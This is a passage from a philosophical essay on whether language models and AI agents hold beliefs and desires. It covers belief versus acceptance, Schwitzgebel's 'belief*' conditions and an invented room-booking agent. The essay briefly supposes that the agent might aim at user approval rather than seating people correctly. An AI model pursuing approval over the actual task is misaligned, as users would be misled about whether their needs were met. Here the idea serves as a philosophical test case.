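Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about belief, because most theories of belief also require dispositions to act. They quote a 1984 formula of Robert Stalnaker's, on which someone desires an outcome if she is inclined to do things that would probably produce it, assuming her beliefs are true. She believes that P if she is inclined to do things that would probably get her what she wants, assuming P and her other beliefs are true.

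The best evidence for such dispositions comes from agents, which are language models that use tools such as code editors and web browsers to carry out long tasks. A coding agent divides a job into parts, writes the code, tests it and tries something else when a test fails. It is natural to say that the agent believes the code has an error and wants to fix it. But the user sets its goal, and the agents Goldstein and Levinstein describe start each session without memory of the last. Fine-tuning also seems to produce tendencies that depend heavily on the prompt, where a small change in wording can change what a model does.

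Goldstein and Levinstein consider two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that the one playing chess wants to win and the one writing poetry does not. Or perhaps a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation. The first reply makes beliefs much less useful for prediction, since knowing what a model believed in one conversation would help little in predicting what it does in another. The second is hard to test, because almost any answer could be an attempt to please someone. They leave open whether either reply succeeds.

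### Believing and going along

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that looking inside a model will not settle such questions unless researchers also study how it behaves in many settings. One of their reasons is that probes can't distinguish belief from what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, and plan her case accordingly, without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she does and has to be fairly coherent, so a state in a model could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and still be an acceptance rather than a belief.

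Friedman and Duede say that philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the evidence or the stakes. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with practical needs.

However, changing the stakes can change an agent's behaviour without changing its degree of belief. Suppose an agent is 95 per cent sure that an address is right, and checking it costs £20. If a wrong address would cost £100, the expected loss from not checking is £5, so it isn't worth checking. If a wrong address would cost £10,000, the expected loss is £500, so the agent should check. To show that the agent had merely accepted the address, researchers would need evidence that it was never 95 per cent sure, which a probe might help to provide.

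Friedman and Duede draw a comparison with neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense objects through electric fields, and for some time researchers studied their brains using signals that covered the whole fish. The researchers had to watch the fish catch prey to learn that prey produce much narrower signals. When they used narrow signals in experiments, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede suggest varying the training, the prompt, the available tools and the earlier conversation.

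They cite an experiment by Jiayi Geng and colleagues (2025) as an example. The researchers asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated the issue or read about it, their stated views often shifted, and their choices shifted accordingly.

Friedman and Duede note that one can report this result without mentioning beliefs, and it is useful to anyone deploying a model. But it doesn't show whether the model changed its belief or went along with the last thing it read, and more behaviour of the same kind might not settle this. There would be better evidence for a change of belief if an internal state that marked "a ban would reduce waste" as true also changed, and stayed changed when the model took on an unrelated task. Their argument therefore supports studying behaviour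 alongside activations more than giving priority to behaviour.

### Belief on the surface

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Eric Schwitzgebel holds that a system with all the right dispositions has the belief, whatever is inside it. On his view, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them and to think less of a friend's taste if the friend buys them. An alien with a completely different brain could believe it too. A probe could still help predict what a system will do, but the belief would not consist in the state the probe reads.

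Because feelings are among these dispositions, Schwitzgebel doubts that a system without consciousness could fully believe anything. To avoid waiting for an answer about consciousness, he defines "belief*", which leaves feelings out. A language model believes* that P if it meets conditions like these:

1. It consistently says P, or something to the same effect, when asked.
2. It often says P, or things consistent with P, when P is relevant to something else it is writing.
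3. It rarely denies P or claims not to know.
4. It draws obvious conclusions from P and its other beliefs* when they matter.
5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless it meets new evidence against P.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel thought that language models generally did not meet these conditions, though they came close for common knowledge such as the capital of France. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and correctly concluded that the answer was cobalt. He added that the situation was changing fast, so his examples are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

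His conditions handle the story about Paris well. A model that places Paris in Australia for three pages, but in France whenever someone really asks, believes* that Paris is in France. But we have to decide which occasions count as really asking. If a user tells the model to play a geography teacher who gets everything wrong, its false answers shouldn't count, because it is only pretending. Pretending is also an attitude and would need the same kind of account.

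The conditions also don't explain what the model's words mean. They specify when a model believes* that Paris is in France, but "Paris" refers to Paris because of how people use the name. Schwitzgebel's other example, which depends less on language, is a nursing robot that left some pills in a drawer yesterday. Someone has since secretly moved them. When the patient is due to take them, the robot rolls to the original drawer. It is natural to say that the robot thinks the pills are there, because this explains where it goes and why it doesn't find them.

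### Booking a room

The robot's mistake is easy to describe because we assume its goal is to fetch the pills. According to Whyte's principle, a belief's truth condition is whatever ensures that the actions it causes succeed. This principle also takes the agent's desires as given, and an invented task shows how much it depends on that assumption.

Suppose a company's software agent books meeting rooms from a list. Users ask it 100 times for a room for eight. Each time, it finds a room listed as having eight seats, enters an internal state, R, and books the room. In ten cases the list is out of date and the room has only six seats. The users also trust the list, and they approve every confirmation when it arrives.

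| If the agent wants | R is true if | Successes | Times R is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| eight people to have seats | the room has at least eight seats | 90 | 10 |
| the booking to agree with the list | the list gives the room at least eight seats | 100 | 0 |
| the user to approve the confirmation | the user believes the room has at least eight seats | 100 | 0 |

The symbol HORSE raised the same problem, since "horse or cow at night" also fitted every case. The woman's wish to ride favoured "horse", but we don't know what the agent here wants.

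The agent presumably wants what the user asked for. It can take on the user's goal, as employees often take on other people's goals. But the request gives the agent a desire about seats only if the agent took "a room for eight" to be about seats, and whether it did depends on the content of another of its states.

The abstract of the talk *Does anything matter to an LLM?* goes further, claiming that a model's internal states can play a cognitive role only if the model is an agent with interests of its own, so that success and failure matter to it. If nothing matters to the booking agent, the successes in all three rows of the table are somebody else's. Ramsey's chicken does have interests, since poison would harm it. But on Shea's theory, training rewards can give a system tasks whether or not it cares about them.

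More tasks would narrow down the content of R. Suppose the company emails the agent that someone has taken two of the eight chairs from a room called Oak, but nobody updates the list. If the agent then books a different room for eight people, tells a group of ten that Oak needs four more chairs, and reports the error in the list, its success at all three tasks depends on how many chairs Oak has. Agreement with the list would not explain its success at any of them.

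An agent that wanted approval could do the same, however, if it expected the users to have heard about the chairs. Researchers could tell it that nobody else has read the email and see whether it still avoids Oak, but this distinguishes the two goals only if the agent believes the researchers. Any test of its desires assumes something about its beliefs, and vice versa. Stalnaker's formula is circular in the same way, because it defines belief and desire in terms of each other.

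Whyte tried to escape this problem by starting with desires whose satisfaction makes a person more likely to act in the same way again. If the agent's weights stay fixed after training, choosing a room well doesn't have this effect, so his account can apply only to its training. Rewarding the agent when everyone found a seat would favor the first row, while rewarding it when a judge liked the confirmation would favor the third. This approach doesn't presuppose the agent's beliefs, but it explains desires through selection, as Papineau did. Someone with only the record of the 100 bookings could not tell which row was right.
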